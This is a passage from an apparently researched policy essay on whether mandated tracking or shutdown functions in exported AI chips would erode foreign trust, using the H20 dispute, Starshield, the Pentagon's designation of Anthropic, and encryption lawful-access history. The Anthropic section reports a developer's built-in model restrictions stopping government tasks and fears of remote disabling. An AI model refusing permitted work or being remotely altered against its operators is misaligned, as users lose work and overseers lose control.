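Its public statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature". The state news agency Xinhua (2025) repeated both grounds. Neither account describes a flaw in the H20 or a test that found one. heise online's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* traced the first ground to a bipartisan bill from May 2025, the month the Chip Security Act reached Congress.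 That bill was not yet law, and it would have required location checks rather than an off-switch.

The second ground may be a loose reading of public research. James Petrie argued in 2024 that Nvidia could add licensing to some existing chips through new firmware, but he was not claiming that the H20 already contained it. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", and soon afterwards published its general case against kill switches. Even if the denial was true, it covered only the chips as sold. A customer who installs Nvidia's next firmware update has to trust that too, and by then American law might require something new.

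Chinese authorities also questioned large technology companies that relied on the chip. More than a year later, Hart (2026) reported in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that Chinese buyers were avoiding American chips even when licences were available. Not all buyers were avoiding them, since Nvidia still legally sells less advanced chips in China.

It is hard to know how much of this avoidance comes from fear of a remote shutdown. Beijing also wants a domestic chip industry, and Hart puts its planned investment in AI computing at $532 billion over five years. A security scare about Nvidia helps Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, so the regulator's complaint deserves the same suspicion as Nvidia's denial. The affair is poor evidence about the H20, but it does suggest that a proposed mandate can give a foreign government grounds for complaint before it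 becomes law, even if the chip has no such function.

### A speed limit on Ukraine's drones

America's friends have begun to express similar fears. Ukraine's forces put terminals for Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service, on many of their drones. On 12 November 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that somebody was systematically blocking the service on terminals moving faster than 161 kilometres an hour, both along the front and in Russian-occupied territory. At that speed, Ukrainian interceptors struggle to catch Russia's jet-powered drones. According to Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*, SpaceX called the claim false and said nothing had changed. Altman could not verify Ukraine's account, but quoted Rob Lee, a military analyst, who had heard about the same limit from a Ukrainian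 unit.

Ukraine had made a similar complaint in October, before the service recovered. Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder, said then that any limit was a matter for the US military and the Trump administration. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk had given the order, though its sources disagreed about the circumstances.

The November dispute was no clearer. Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington wrote on 25 November that the US government had not yet explained who had limited the service or why, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. still claims ignorance on who limited Ukraine’s access to Starshield* (2026). A week later, *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Kyiv said SpaceX had cited a technical issue, while Musk maintained that he had restricted only Starlink.

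Zelensky's account implies that someone applied a limit that depended partly on each terminal's location, much as geofencing would on an AI chip, while SpaceX's implies that nobody imposed a new limit. Ukraine, in the middle of a war, spent nearly three weeks unable to establish which account was true. A slowdown is harder to interpret than a shutdown because it can look like a fault. Offline licensing might be better for buyers in this respect, provided the rules were public, because a chip's owner would at least know who had refused to renew the licence.

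Cook (2026), in *Europe and US on collision course over Starshield*, reported that the affair had fuelled European fears about relying on the current US administration for security. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, said the United States knew that Ukraine and other European countries were "simply not able to protect our citizens" without these satellites. Denmark is a longstanding American ally, and the US government would presumably leave itself off any list it compiled of untrustworthy governments.

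Starshield is not an AI system, though, and neither side attributes the alleged limit to a law requiring SpaceX to build in such a limit. Ukraine depends on satellites that SpaceX operates, so it is more like a customer using a model on a developer's servers than a company that owns its chips. The United States has also used existing export controls to cut off access to new Anthropic models. Foreign buyers are therefore already exposed to American decisions, and critics of a mandate need to show how it would add to that exposure.

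Mandated oversight could add a lot to the power Washington already has over other countries' chips. If Washington turned against a country today, it could stop new chips from arriving, but the ones already in that country's data centres would mostly keep working. A required shutdown function would let Washington turn those off too. A location check could only show Washington where they were.

### The Pentagon as a worried customer

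The US Defense Department has expressed much the same fear about an American supplier. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but continued to prohibit lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence contracts.

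The department's justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries. Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations, and that the military would be running a "black box" that might contain backdoors. His warning closely resembles China's complaint about the H20.

Two courts have reached opposite conclusions about the designation, under different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Lin found it undisputed that once a model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts. To change the model, it has to supply a new one, which the department and its cloud providers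 test before use. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim about backdoors. Lin concluded that the designation was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

A month later, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas, which left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. The majority therefore treated Anthropic's influence over Claude's behaviour as a security risk, but these grounds do not depend on Anthropic being able to switch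 off a deployed model remotely.

The judges disagreed about whether motive matters. The majority thought the law covers "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress meant the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception.

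Foreign governments could apply the majority's reasoning to their own purchases. An official in Paris or New Delhi could reject an American chip with a required off-switch because somebody in the United States could stop it from working, without having to show that Washington had bad intentions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

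Lin's findings also suggest that a cautious foreign customer might ask to run a model on systems the developer can't reach. A government with this arrangement wouldn't have to worry about a remote shutdown, though it would still have to trust how the developer trained the model. Developers of the most capable closed models rarely offer this to foreign customers, partly because the copy would be easy to steal. Owning a chip doesn't give the same protection if the chip needs a renewed licence to keep working.

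### Governments that change their minds

The Anthropic dispute also shows that trust can disappear quickly even when the product stays much the same. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency cleared Anthropic to support top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always included the two prohibitions that caused the dispute. About eight months after the award, under the same president, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk.

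A foreign customer has to allow for equally abrupt changes in Washington's opinion of its own country. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a friendly supplier government turns hostile, if it hasn't already. The chance that this happens within n years is:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is about 23% over the five years that a data centre might keep a set of chips, and about 64% over the 20 years in which a country might build its industry around one supplier. The 5% figure is invented, and the real one would differ from country to country, but a risk that looks tolerable for one purchase can look much worse for a national strategy.

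A law's sponsors can't remove this risk by promising restraint, because a later Congress or president can change the rules. Later officials would also have an easier job than the sponsors, since companies would already have designed the function and customers would already have replaced their old chips. An expiry date would help only in part, because the hardware can stay in place after the legal duty lapses. Joint control offers better protection, as long as no single signatory can stop the chip.

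A country that distrusts the current US administration might trust the next one, and a buyer that expects this may accept a mandate despite a few uncomfortable years.

### Whether buyers can switch

Critics of mandates often predict that foreign buyers will switch to suppliers whose products have no oversight function. In the 1990s, companies made the same prediction about the Clipper Chip, but foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. Countries that want advanced AI chips have far fewer alternatives.

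China is the country best placed to leave, but even its largest supplier, Huawei, is far behind Nvidia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the power supply of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, then worked out which chips would probably fill it. They estimated its working capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that the chips Huawei produces would have, in total, about one twenty-fifth of the computing power of Nvidia's, and thought Huawei unlikely to catch up by 2030.

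Chinese developers are nonetheless moving some of their work to Huawei chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hart had earlier described a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 chips of that generation at a new data centre. Live traffic means answering users' requests, which a company can spread over many separate groups of chips. Training the largest models requires far more chips to work closely together, so DeepSeek's statement shows that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for some work, but not whether they can do so for training those models.

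Chinese companies also rent computing abroad, equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Cottier and Bye report estimated sales of 907,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips by the end of March, each with about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Together those chips would equal about 690,000 H100s, less than Chinese companies were renting. A foreign cloud provider can cut off a customer at least as easily as a licence issuer can disable a chip, and Chinese companies evidently accept that risk when they need the computing badly enough.

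Figures for Chinese companies' purchases of Huawei chips in 2027 may be difficult to interpret. Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* how the US government and American AI companies moved together in November to block smuggled chips, rented chips and the use of American models' answers to train Chinese ones. If purchases of Huawei chips rise sharply, critics of mandates may attribute the increase to fear of mandated oversight, when the United States had stopped serving these companies.

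Other countries can't easily follow China's example. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved its plan to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds what it can make. AMD, the other large seller of such chips, is American too, so buying from it would still leave a customer exposed to American law.

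Even a buyer that could get Huawei's chips would give up a lot of performance for independence. By Cottier and Bye's figures, Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each perform like about 2.5 H100s, more than three times as well as the 910C. With equal numbers of chips, a buyer interested only in total output would do better with Nvidia unless it expected to lose about 70% of that output to shutdowns. This comparison ignores prices and electricity. It is also the wrong one for air defence or a power grid, where a shutdown might come when the chips were most needed. A bank could reasonably choose Nvidia while the defence ministry in the same country paid extra for slower chips that nobody abroad could shut down.

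Ukraine is building its own satellite communications system, though Altman notes that even Ukrainian officials admit it won't come close to replacing SpaceX's. Meanwhile, Ukraine keeps using Starshield because, as Cook puts it, there is no real alternative. Over the next few years, buyers are more likely to hedge in this way than to simply leave.

Supporters of tracking reply that some countries may get advanced chips only if the United States can check where the chips are. Such a buyer could reasonably accept location reports. The reply is much weaker for a shutdown function. A country with no other supplier might accept that too, but more because chips are scarce than because it trusts the United States, and it would have strong reason to switch once Huawei or another supplier had chips to spare.

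## Did encryption access granted to one government spread to others?

Foreign buyers can only guess how the US government would use an off-switch in their chips, but governments have been demanding access to encrypted data for more than thirty years. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues predicted that if Britain made companies open their systems to its police, other countries "would certainly follow suit".

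Similar demands in several countries don't prove that access granted to one government spread to others. One government may imitate another by copying its law or citing it as an excuse. It may also compel a company to share a capability the company built for someone else, which is the main risk raised in the jurisdiction argument. Or the demands may have arisen independently, because police everywhere encounter the same encrypted phones. To distinguish these cases, we need to know whether the company already had the capability, who demanded it next, and whether they got it. Access gained by thieves and dishonest employees is a separate matter because it doesn't involve legal demands.

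### The Clipper Chip

The Clipper Chip was the US government's response to AT&T's plan to sell a $1,295 device that encrypted telephone calls. The plan so worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, that it briefed Bill Clinton's team before he took office. Monteiro recounts that the FBI wanted to go further and prepared a memorandum to AT&T citing civil and criminal penalties. The NSA preferred a scheme that would be voluntary but hard to avoid, and the new administration adopted that scheme in 1993.

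Clipper encrypted calls with a secret NSA algorithm. Each call had its own temporary key, and before anyone spoke the device sent a block of data meant for investigators. The block contained the chip's identification number and a copy of the temporary key, which the chip had encrypted with another key unique to itself. A wiretap would then work like this:

1. Investigators recorded the call and opened the block with a key common to all Clipper chips, which gave them the chip's number.
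2. They took the number and their legal authorisation to two escrow agents, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury.
3. Each agent released its component of that chip's unique key.
4. Investigators combined the components, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

One component was useless alone, as a simplified example shows. If the secret were the digit 7, one agent might get a random digit, such as 4, and the other would then get 3, so that the two add up to 7 (dropping the ten from any sum above 9). The agent holding 4 would learn nothing about the secret, because the other digit, and therefore the secret, could be anything from 0 to 9.

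The split prevented a corrupt official at one agency from decrypting calls alone. It protected a foreign bank worried about the US government much less, because both agencies belonged to that government. If the White House wanted both components, no one outside the government could refuse.

The administration hoped to make Clipper the standard through its own purchases, without asking Congress for a law. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 AT&T devices containing the chip, at about $1,000 each.

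The industry expected foreign customers to avoid Clipper devices. This was only a forecast, but exporters had reason to take it seriously. They already complained that US rules, which in practice limited exported encryption to 40-bit keys, hurt them abroad. Clipper used 80-bit keys, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so it had 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, times as many. Even with that advantage, companies thought the American escrow agents would put customers off.

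The US government tried to solve this by persuading other countries to adopt escrow too. Its approach to the OECD failed, and so did its 1996 attempt to get escrow into the Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding agreement on export controls.

Some governments did make their own proposals. Abelson and colleagues recall plans to license encryption only if trusted companies held the keys in escrow. That push ended in 2000 under pressure from industry during the dotcom boom and political resistance from the European Union and others. The idea of escrow spread for a few years, partly because the United States was promoting it, but the access itself did not spread.

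Monteiro's history mentions no foreign government that demanded Clipper's keys. One likely reason is that AT&T didn't have them. A foreign ministry could have threatened the company's business, but the keys were held by two American agencies that it had no power to compel. Escrow with the US government prevented other states from using legal demands to get the keys, but it also made the product unattractive to their citizens.

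By Monteiro's account, the 1994 flaw in Clipper let users defeat the escrow, and nobody found one that exposed their data. Nvidia is therefore misleading when it presents Clipper as a technical failure as well as a political one and writes that researchers found "fundamental flaws" that could let malicious parties tamper with the software. Still, the lack of a known flaw that exposed data doesn't prove that the design was safe, since attackers had little reason to study a system that never caught on.

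The plan failed mainly because of commercial and political opposition. More than 50,000 people signed an open letter to Clinton warning that it would reduce privacy and slow innovation. Manufacturers disliked depending on government-authorised suppliers and paying $15 to $25 for a chip when software could often encrypt at almost no extra cost. The administration tried a software version, which opponents called Clipper II. In 1996 a committee set up at Congress's request criticised key parts of the strategy. Clipper's opponents had feared that the committee would side with the government because many of its members came from law enforcement and intelligence.

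### China and Russia

In early 2015, China's legislature was considering a draft counter-terrorism law that would have required technology companies to hand over encryption keys and build in ways for the authorities to monitor users. That March, President Barack Obama told Reuters he had raised the plan with Xi Jinping and that China would have to change it to do business with the United States.

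Obama was in a weak position to object because his own FBI director, James Comey, had been campaigning since the previous autumn for access to encrypted phones. David Cameron had called for something similar in Britain. When the law passed in December 2015, Li Shouwei, a Chinese legislative official, told reporters that its rule on technical help was basically the same as what other major countries did.

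The final law dropped the draft's requirements that companies submit their encryption for official vetting and keep users' data in China. But it still required telecoms and internet companies to give the police and security services technical interfaces, decryption and other help in terrorism cases. American pressure may have helped to narrow the law, though the draft would also have burdened Chinese businesses.

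China seems to have imitated the West only in how it argued for its law. Beijing defended the law by pointing to Western demands, which was easier because those demands were real. But the draft was public by November 2014, a year before the British government published the bill that became its own surveillance law. China's government already had extensive control over the internet and wanted more, so it would probably have passed a similar law even if Comey and Cameron had said nothing.

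Apple's cloud service in China is a more practical example of how a government gets access. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that a local company, GCBD, operates iCloud on the mainland, and that Apple's privacy statement says customers' photos, documents and other iCloud data are stored inside China. Chinese officials can therefore make demands of a Chinese company for data stored in their own country, without first persuading Apple to share something it built for the FBI. This doesn't show how much data they have obtained, but it does suggest that control over a local operator can be more useful to a government than a foreign precedent.

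Since the 1990s, Russia had required telephone companies to connect surveillance equipment for its security service, the FSB. In 2016 it extended this approach to online messaging, requiring services to store messages for up to six months and give the FSB what it needed to decrypt them. Britain's surveillance law received final approval a few months later. The British bill had been public for most of the previous year, so Russia could have imitated it, but Russia's own earlier rules are enough to explain its 2016 law.

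In 2017 the FSB suspected six users of the messaging service Telegram of terrorism-related activities and demanded information to decrypt their messages. Telegram said it could not provide this for its end-to-end encrypted chats, which only the sender and recipient can read, without weakening encryption for everyone. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered the service blocked in 2018. Many Russians went on using it, and the authorities lifted the ban in 2020.

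In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a case brought by Telegram user Anton Podchasov, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia could not require providers to maintain the ability to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages. Monteiro explains that the judges found the requirement disproportionate because it endangered all users. One commentator whom Monteiro quotes thinks the ruling might still allow a decryption requirement if someone invents a method that does not weaken everyone's security.

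The judgment could do little for Russians, because Russia had left the European human rights system in 2022. It may matter more in Britain, which is still a member and whose courts must take the European court's rulings into account. So a failed Russian demand has given companies an argument against similar demands from democratic governments.

### Australia's version of a British power

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which orders a communications company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The notice can require the company to be able to remove encryption that it applied itself. Companies based abroad can also receive notices. A judicial commissioner must agree that a notice is necessary and proportionate before the minister issues it.

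Two years later Australia passed its Assistance and Access Act, which contains three powers for obtaining help from companies. Mann, Daly and Molnar (2020) write in *Regulatory arbitrage and transnational surveillance* that all three "seem (at least at face value)" to draw on the British law. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help through a technical assistance request. If it refuses, they can compel help with a technical assistance notice. The Attorney-General can also issue a technical capability notice, which has the same name as the British instrument and orders a company to develop new ways of helping.

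Australia did not copy the requirement that a judge approve technical capability notices. Its law also reaches further, covering any provider of an electronic service with at least one user in Australia. The law bars the government from requiring companies to introduce a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology, but a weakness introduced selectively into a particular person's device does not count as systemic.

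Mann and colleagues call Australia the weak link in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. Each of the other members has a constitution, a bill of rights or a human rights treaty that people can rely on in court, but Australia has no comprehensive federal protection of human rights. Australia may also use its encryption access powers to help enforce foreign laws against serious crimes. A foreign police force that could not get an order at home could, in theory, ask its Australian counterparts to get one for it.

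Police have taken advantage of Australian law before. In an earlier operation against child abuse, investigators moved a website to servers in Australia, where Queensland police could run it undercover without facing prosecution for doing so. But Mann and colleagues don't identify any ally that has used the 2018 Act to get around its own encryption rules. They say secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any has.

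Police made only seven voluntary requests in the year to mid-2019, none of them about terrorism, which had been the main justification for the law. By November 2019 officials had used voluntary requests 25 times, which may include some of those seven, and had reported no compulsory notices. Mann and colleagues suggest that companies may have been complying when first asked, in which case the threat of a compulsory notice was enough to make them comply.

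This is the best case for imitation, though the Australian and British laws resemble each other at least partly because allies were pursuing a common policy. In August 2018, a month before the Australian government introduced its bill, ministers from all five countries issued a joint statement on encryption. They encouraged companies to provide access voluntarily and warned that they might legislate if companies did not.

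Some members of the alliance did not go as far. Mann and colleagues compared the five countries in 2020 and found that neither the United States nor Canada had a specific law that let the authorities compel decryption. New Zealand had a narrower duty, dating from 2013, and no plan to copy its allies.

The country that borrowed the British power was a friendly democracy, not an authoritarian state, but it still left out the requirement for a judge's approval. This is a milder version of what the jurisdiction argument predicts. A legislature can carefully limit a power, but it can't control which of those limits other countries keep when they copy it.

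### Apple's photo scanner

Apple's plan for client-side scanning, announced in August 2021, covered only photos being uploaded to iCloud. Once an account reached a threshold, initially 30 matches with known abuse images, Apple's servers would check the matches again, and a person would then review the images. Three respected cryptographers reviewed the design favourably, but many critics of exceptional access thought it worse than key escrow because it would search everybody's photos without a warrant or suspicion.

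No law required Apple to build the scanner, and no government had formally demanded it. Monteiro reports speculation that Apple hoped to satisfy officials before strengthening iCloud's encryption, which the FBI had reportedly pressed it not to do. If so, Apple built the scanner in response to government pressure.

Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after criticism (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*), so nobody could test the critics' fear that governments would make the company widen the search.

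Soon after Apple's announcement, the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to scan for abuse images, including on users' devices. The Commission had already said in July 2020, more than a year before the announcement, that it would propose a duty to detect such images. Apple may have made scanning on devices look more practical without giving the Commission the idea. By early 2026 the proposal no longer made such scanning mandatory, although some opponents feared that other provisions could bring it back.

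Apple still faced pressure after it dropped the scanner. It later offered stronger encryption for iCloud without scanning, and the British government objected.

### Britain's orders to Apple

Apple's standard iCloud service encrypts users' data, but Apple keeps the keys in its data centres and can decrypt most of the data if a court or agency lawfully requires it. With an optional feature called Advanced Data Protection, the keys for backups, photos, notes and many other files stay on the user's devices, so Apple cannot decrypt those files.

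In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to maintain access to data stored on iCloud by users anywhere in the world. According to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*, the order appears to have been a technical capability notice. Companies cannot legally disclose that they have received such notices. Within weeks Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and told existing users that they would eventually have to turn it off.

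The US government objected strongly. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Donald Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China". The Financial Times later reported that the order had covered Americans' data. Martin notes that this appears to contradict an agreement between the two countries that bars each from intentionally targeting the other's citizens.

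Britain reportedly withdrew that notice in 2025 and issued another that applied only to British users. Constantin (2026) attributes the withdrawal to American pressure in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*. Apple's first legal challenge ended because circumstances had changed. The company filed another in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*.

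On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about British surveillance, confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the judges rejected the government's claim that confirming the notice's existence would harm national security. They did not publish the notice or decide whether it was lawful. The main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. Apple argues, among other things, that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, so *Podchasov* may come up.

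The government says that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". This is fair for most iCloud accounts, which Apple could always open. For people using Advanced Data Protection, the notice would require Apple to restore an ability it had deliberately given up. When a company says it cannot provide access, a government may therefore treat that inability as the problem to fix.

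So far Apple has avoided building a way into accounts protected by the feature. Martin writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied by withdrawing the feature from Britain. As of November 2026, existing British users still had no deadline for turning it off, and Apple said on its support page that the feature remained available everywhere else. Liberty (2026), a campaign group also challenging the notices, cites an estimate of about 40 million iCloud users in Britain.

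The outcome counts against a simple version of the jurisdiction argument. Apple was able to respond to the British government by weakening its product only in Britain. People elsewhere also lost some protection, though less, because a British user's backup can contain messages from friends abroad. A company can do this when a feature depends on an account and the account's country. Abelson and colleagues had shown that it would be much harder for phones that cross borders.

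The narrowing of the first order is less reassuring for smaller countries. An order with worldwide reach would have covered Danes and Malaysians as well as Americans, but the known pressure that ended it came from the US government. A complaint from another ally might have failed. The episode shows that a government with a good reputation can claim access to the data of people far outside its borders, and that another powerful government may restrain it more effectively than its own courts.

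### Imitation, compulsion or coincidence

More of these demands probably arose independently than opponents of exceptional access usually admit. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Brazilian authorities who wanted to investigate corruption, Indian police who wanted to stop mob violence and Germans who wanted to prevent hate crimes against refugees. Encryption hindered these officials' own work, so they had reason to demand access regardless of British or American law. Brazilian courts ordered the suspension of WhatsApp after it adopted end-to-end encryption, although the country's Supreme Court stayed the order.

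Allied governments did imitate one another. The Five Eyes statement, the Australian notices and the escrow proposals of the 1990s are hard to explain otherwise. American and British officials also encouraged imitation, and CEPA reports that in 2019 the FBI drafted a resolution for Interpol, the international police organisation, calling for exceptional access. The evidence that China imitated Western governments is mostly what Chinese officials said to defend a law they had their own reasons to want. Western demands still did harm by helping those officials defend the law, which weakens the objections democracies can make, but this is a smaller harm than giving China a law it would not otherwise have had.

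There is much less evidence of compulsion. No government in these cases is known to have legally forced a company to hand over a capability it had built under another government's mandate. Critics of the jurisdiction argument could cite this as evidence that thirty years of warnings were false alarms.

The encryption disputes provide little evidence about whether access granted to one government spreads to others, because companies hardly ever built the capabilities in question. Clipper never caught on, Apple abandoned its scanner before release, and Telegram refused to weaken its encryption. Apple also withdrew a feature in Britain instead of building a way around it. Opponents of access won or partly won most of these disputes, so nobody found out what other governments would have done if those opponents had lost. Learning that from encryption would require a widely used product with a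 mandated capability, sold for years in many countries by a company that held the keys.

Two cases give some evidence of what happens when a company has its own reasons for being able to decrypt data. In a Canadian case that Mann and colleagues describe, BlackBerry gave police a key that let them decrypt about a million messages. Heavily redacted court records leave the legal basis and extent of its help unclear. Apple has long given British police data that it could decrypt. These cases support the premise that a company able to comply will find it hard to refuse. But in both, the company had customers in the government's territory, and the government could plausibly claim to be investigating crime, so the cases don't show that a company would comply with every government that asked.

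Some companies have stopped operating in countries that mandated encryption backdoors, according to CEPA, which names China and Russia as the leaders among those countries. CEPA also reports that WhatsApp, Apple and Signal promised to leave Britain if proposed laws forced them to break their encryption. When Apple received its notice, though, it withdrew a feature from Britain and stayed in the market. Apple gave up less this way than it would have by leaving, but this left the British government with access to the data of customers who would otherwise have used the feature. A government with tens of millions of Apple customers in its country can expect the company to look for such a compromise, while one with a tiny market has less bargaining power.

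Secrecy makes all these conclusions less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret order has a 30% chance of becoming public within two years. If three governments had each issued one, and the chances were independent, there would be a 34% chance (0.7³) that none had become public after two years. With ten orders, the chance would be only about 3%. The lack of publicly known orders is therefore decent evidence against widespread copying, but not against a few hidden cases. This evidence is stronger for Advanced Data Protection, because customers would notice if Apple withdrew the feature from a whole country, than for data Apple can already open, which it could hand over without changing anything customers would see.

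## Were lawful-access systems misused by intruders and insiders?

A company that could refuse every foreign demand could still lose control of its access system to a hacker or a dishonest employee. Telephone networks have a long record of such losses, because governments have required phone companies to build in wiretap functions for decades. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires carriers to be able to pick out one customer's calls and pass them to the police when a court orders a tap. One of the carrier's own employees has to activate each tap. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, extended the law to broadband and internet telephone companies in 2005, according to its *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025).

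By 2015, Abelson and colleagues knew of "a small but troubling number of cases" in which states and others had exploited weaknesses related to lawful-access requirements. Some of these cases are better evidence against mandates than others. In some, intruders used the wiretap function itself against customers, while in others they got in by another route and found surveillance records among much other data.

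### Greece and Italy

The clearest case of the first kind comes from Athens. Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from hundreds of pages of testimony to the Greek parliament. Shortly before the August 2004 Olympics, somebody installed unauthorised software in the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, and used the network's built-in wiretap function to tap about 100 phones. The victims included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, an employee of the US embassy, and peace and civil rights activists. Abelson and colleagues say the tapping lasted ten months, but Prevelakis and Spinellis's chronology suggests about seven, from early August 2004 until early March 2005.

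Vodafone found the software by accident, after it asked its supplier Ericsson why some text messages had not arrived. The head of Vodafone Greece ordered the software's removal two days before telling the government, and the removal probably warned the culprits. The company also failed to preserve records that investigators needed, and a Greek regulator fined it €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis published their account in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible.

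Somebody spied on the Greek government through a wiretap function that Ericsson offered for police use. Greek law apparently wasn't the reason the function was in Vodafone's network. Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's lawful-interception package, and the function arrived with a general software upgrade in early 2003, without the management software that staff would normally use to control it. A Greek decree setting out interception procedures took effect only on 10 March 2005, the day the prime minister learned that his phone was bugged. The case fits the jurisdiction argument rather well, although no foreign ministry had to make a legal demand.

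The Vodafone case doesn't show that every wiretap function will be misused. Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* includes slightly different lessons from two computer scientists who later signed *Keys Under Doormats*. Matt Blaze thought that interception functions invite abuse. Steven Bellovin agreed, but put more weight on logging and procedure, which Spinellis had found badly lacking at Vodafone. Better records might have exposed the tapping months earlier, or at least identified who did it.

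In Italy, the suspects were employees of Telecom Italia, the former state telephone monopoly, who apparently helped to spy on about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. Insiders don't have to break in, so defences against foreign hackers would have done little for these victims. The total doesn't separate people tapped through functions built for the courts from people spied on in other ways, so the case is good evidence that a carrier's own staff can be a threat but weaker evidence that a wiretap mandate caused the spying.

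### Google's list and the NSA's tests

Chinese agents who hacked into Google looked through its database of surveillance targets. Abelson and colleagues presumed that the agents wanted to find out whom American investigators were watching. A spy who learns that the FBI has asked for his emails can flee or start sending false ones. Lawful access created something worth stealing, but there is no sign that it let the hackers in. The list also did not depend on a mandate to redesign Google's systems, since any company that answers court orders for its users' data will probably keep some record of those orders.

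Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA found security problems in every telephone switch submitted to it for testing. Switches are the machines that connect calls, and manufacturers had built these ones to comply with wiretap rules. They also report that an IBM researcher concluded in 2010 that a published Cisco design for tapping internet traffic was insecure. Several European carriers had already installed insecure versions.

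These findings concern weaknesses, not misuse, and their strength as evidence depends partly on how many switches the NSA tested. If it picked three at random and all three had problems, the true share of flawed switches could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With ten out of ten, the minimum would be 74%. A fair comparison would also need switches without wiretap functions, because most complicated software has security flaws. Still, manufacturers have a strong incentive to send the NSA their best work, so problems in every switch tested are a bad sign.

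### Salt Typhoon

The largest known case came to light in autumn 2024. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, had broken into communications companies in dozens of countries. The victims included at least nine American providers, among them Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (Nextgov/FCW, 2024) reported around 80 victims worldwide by December 2024.

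In a joint statement that November, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The agencies said the hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

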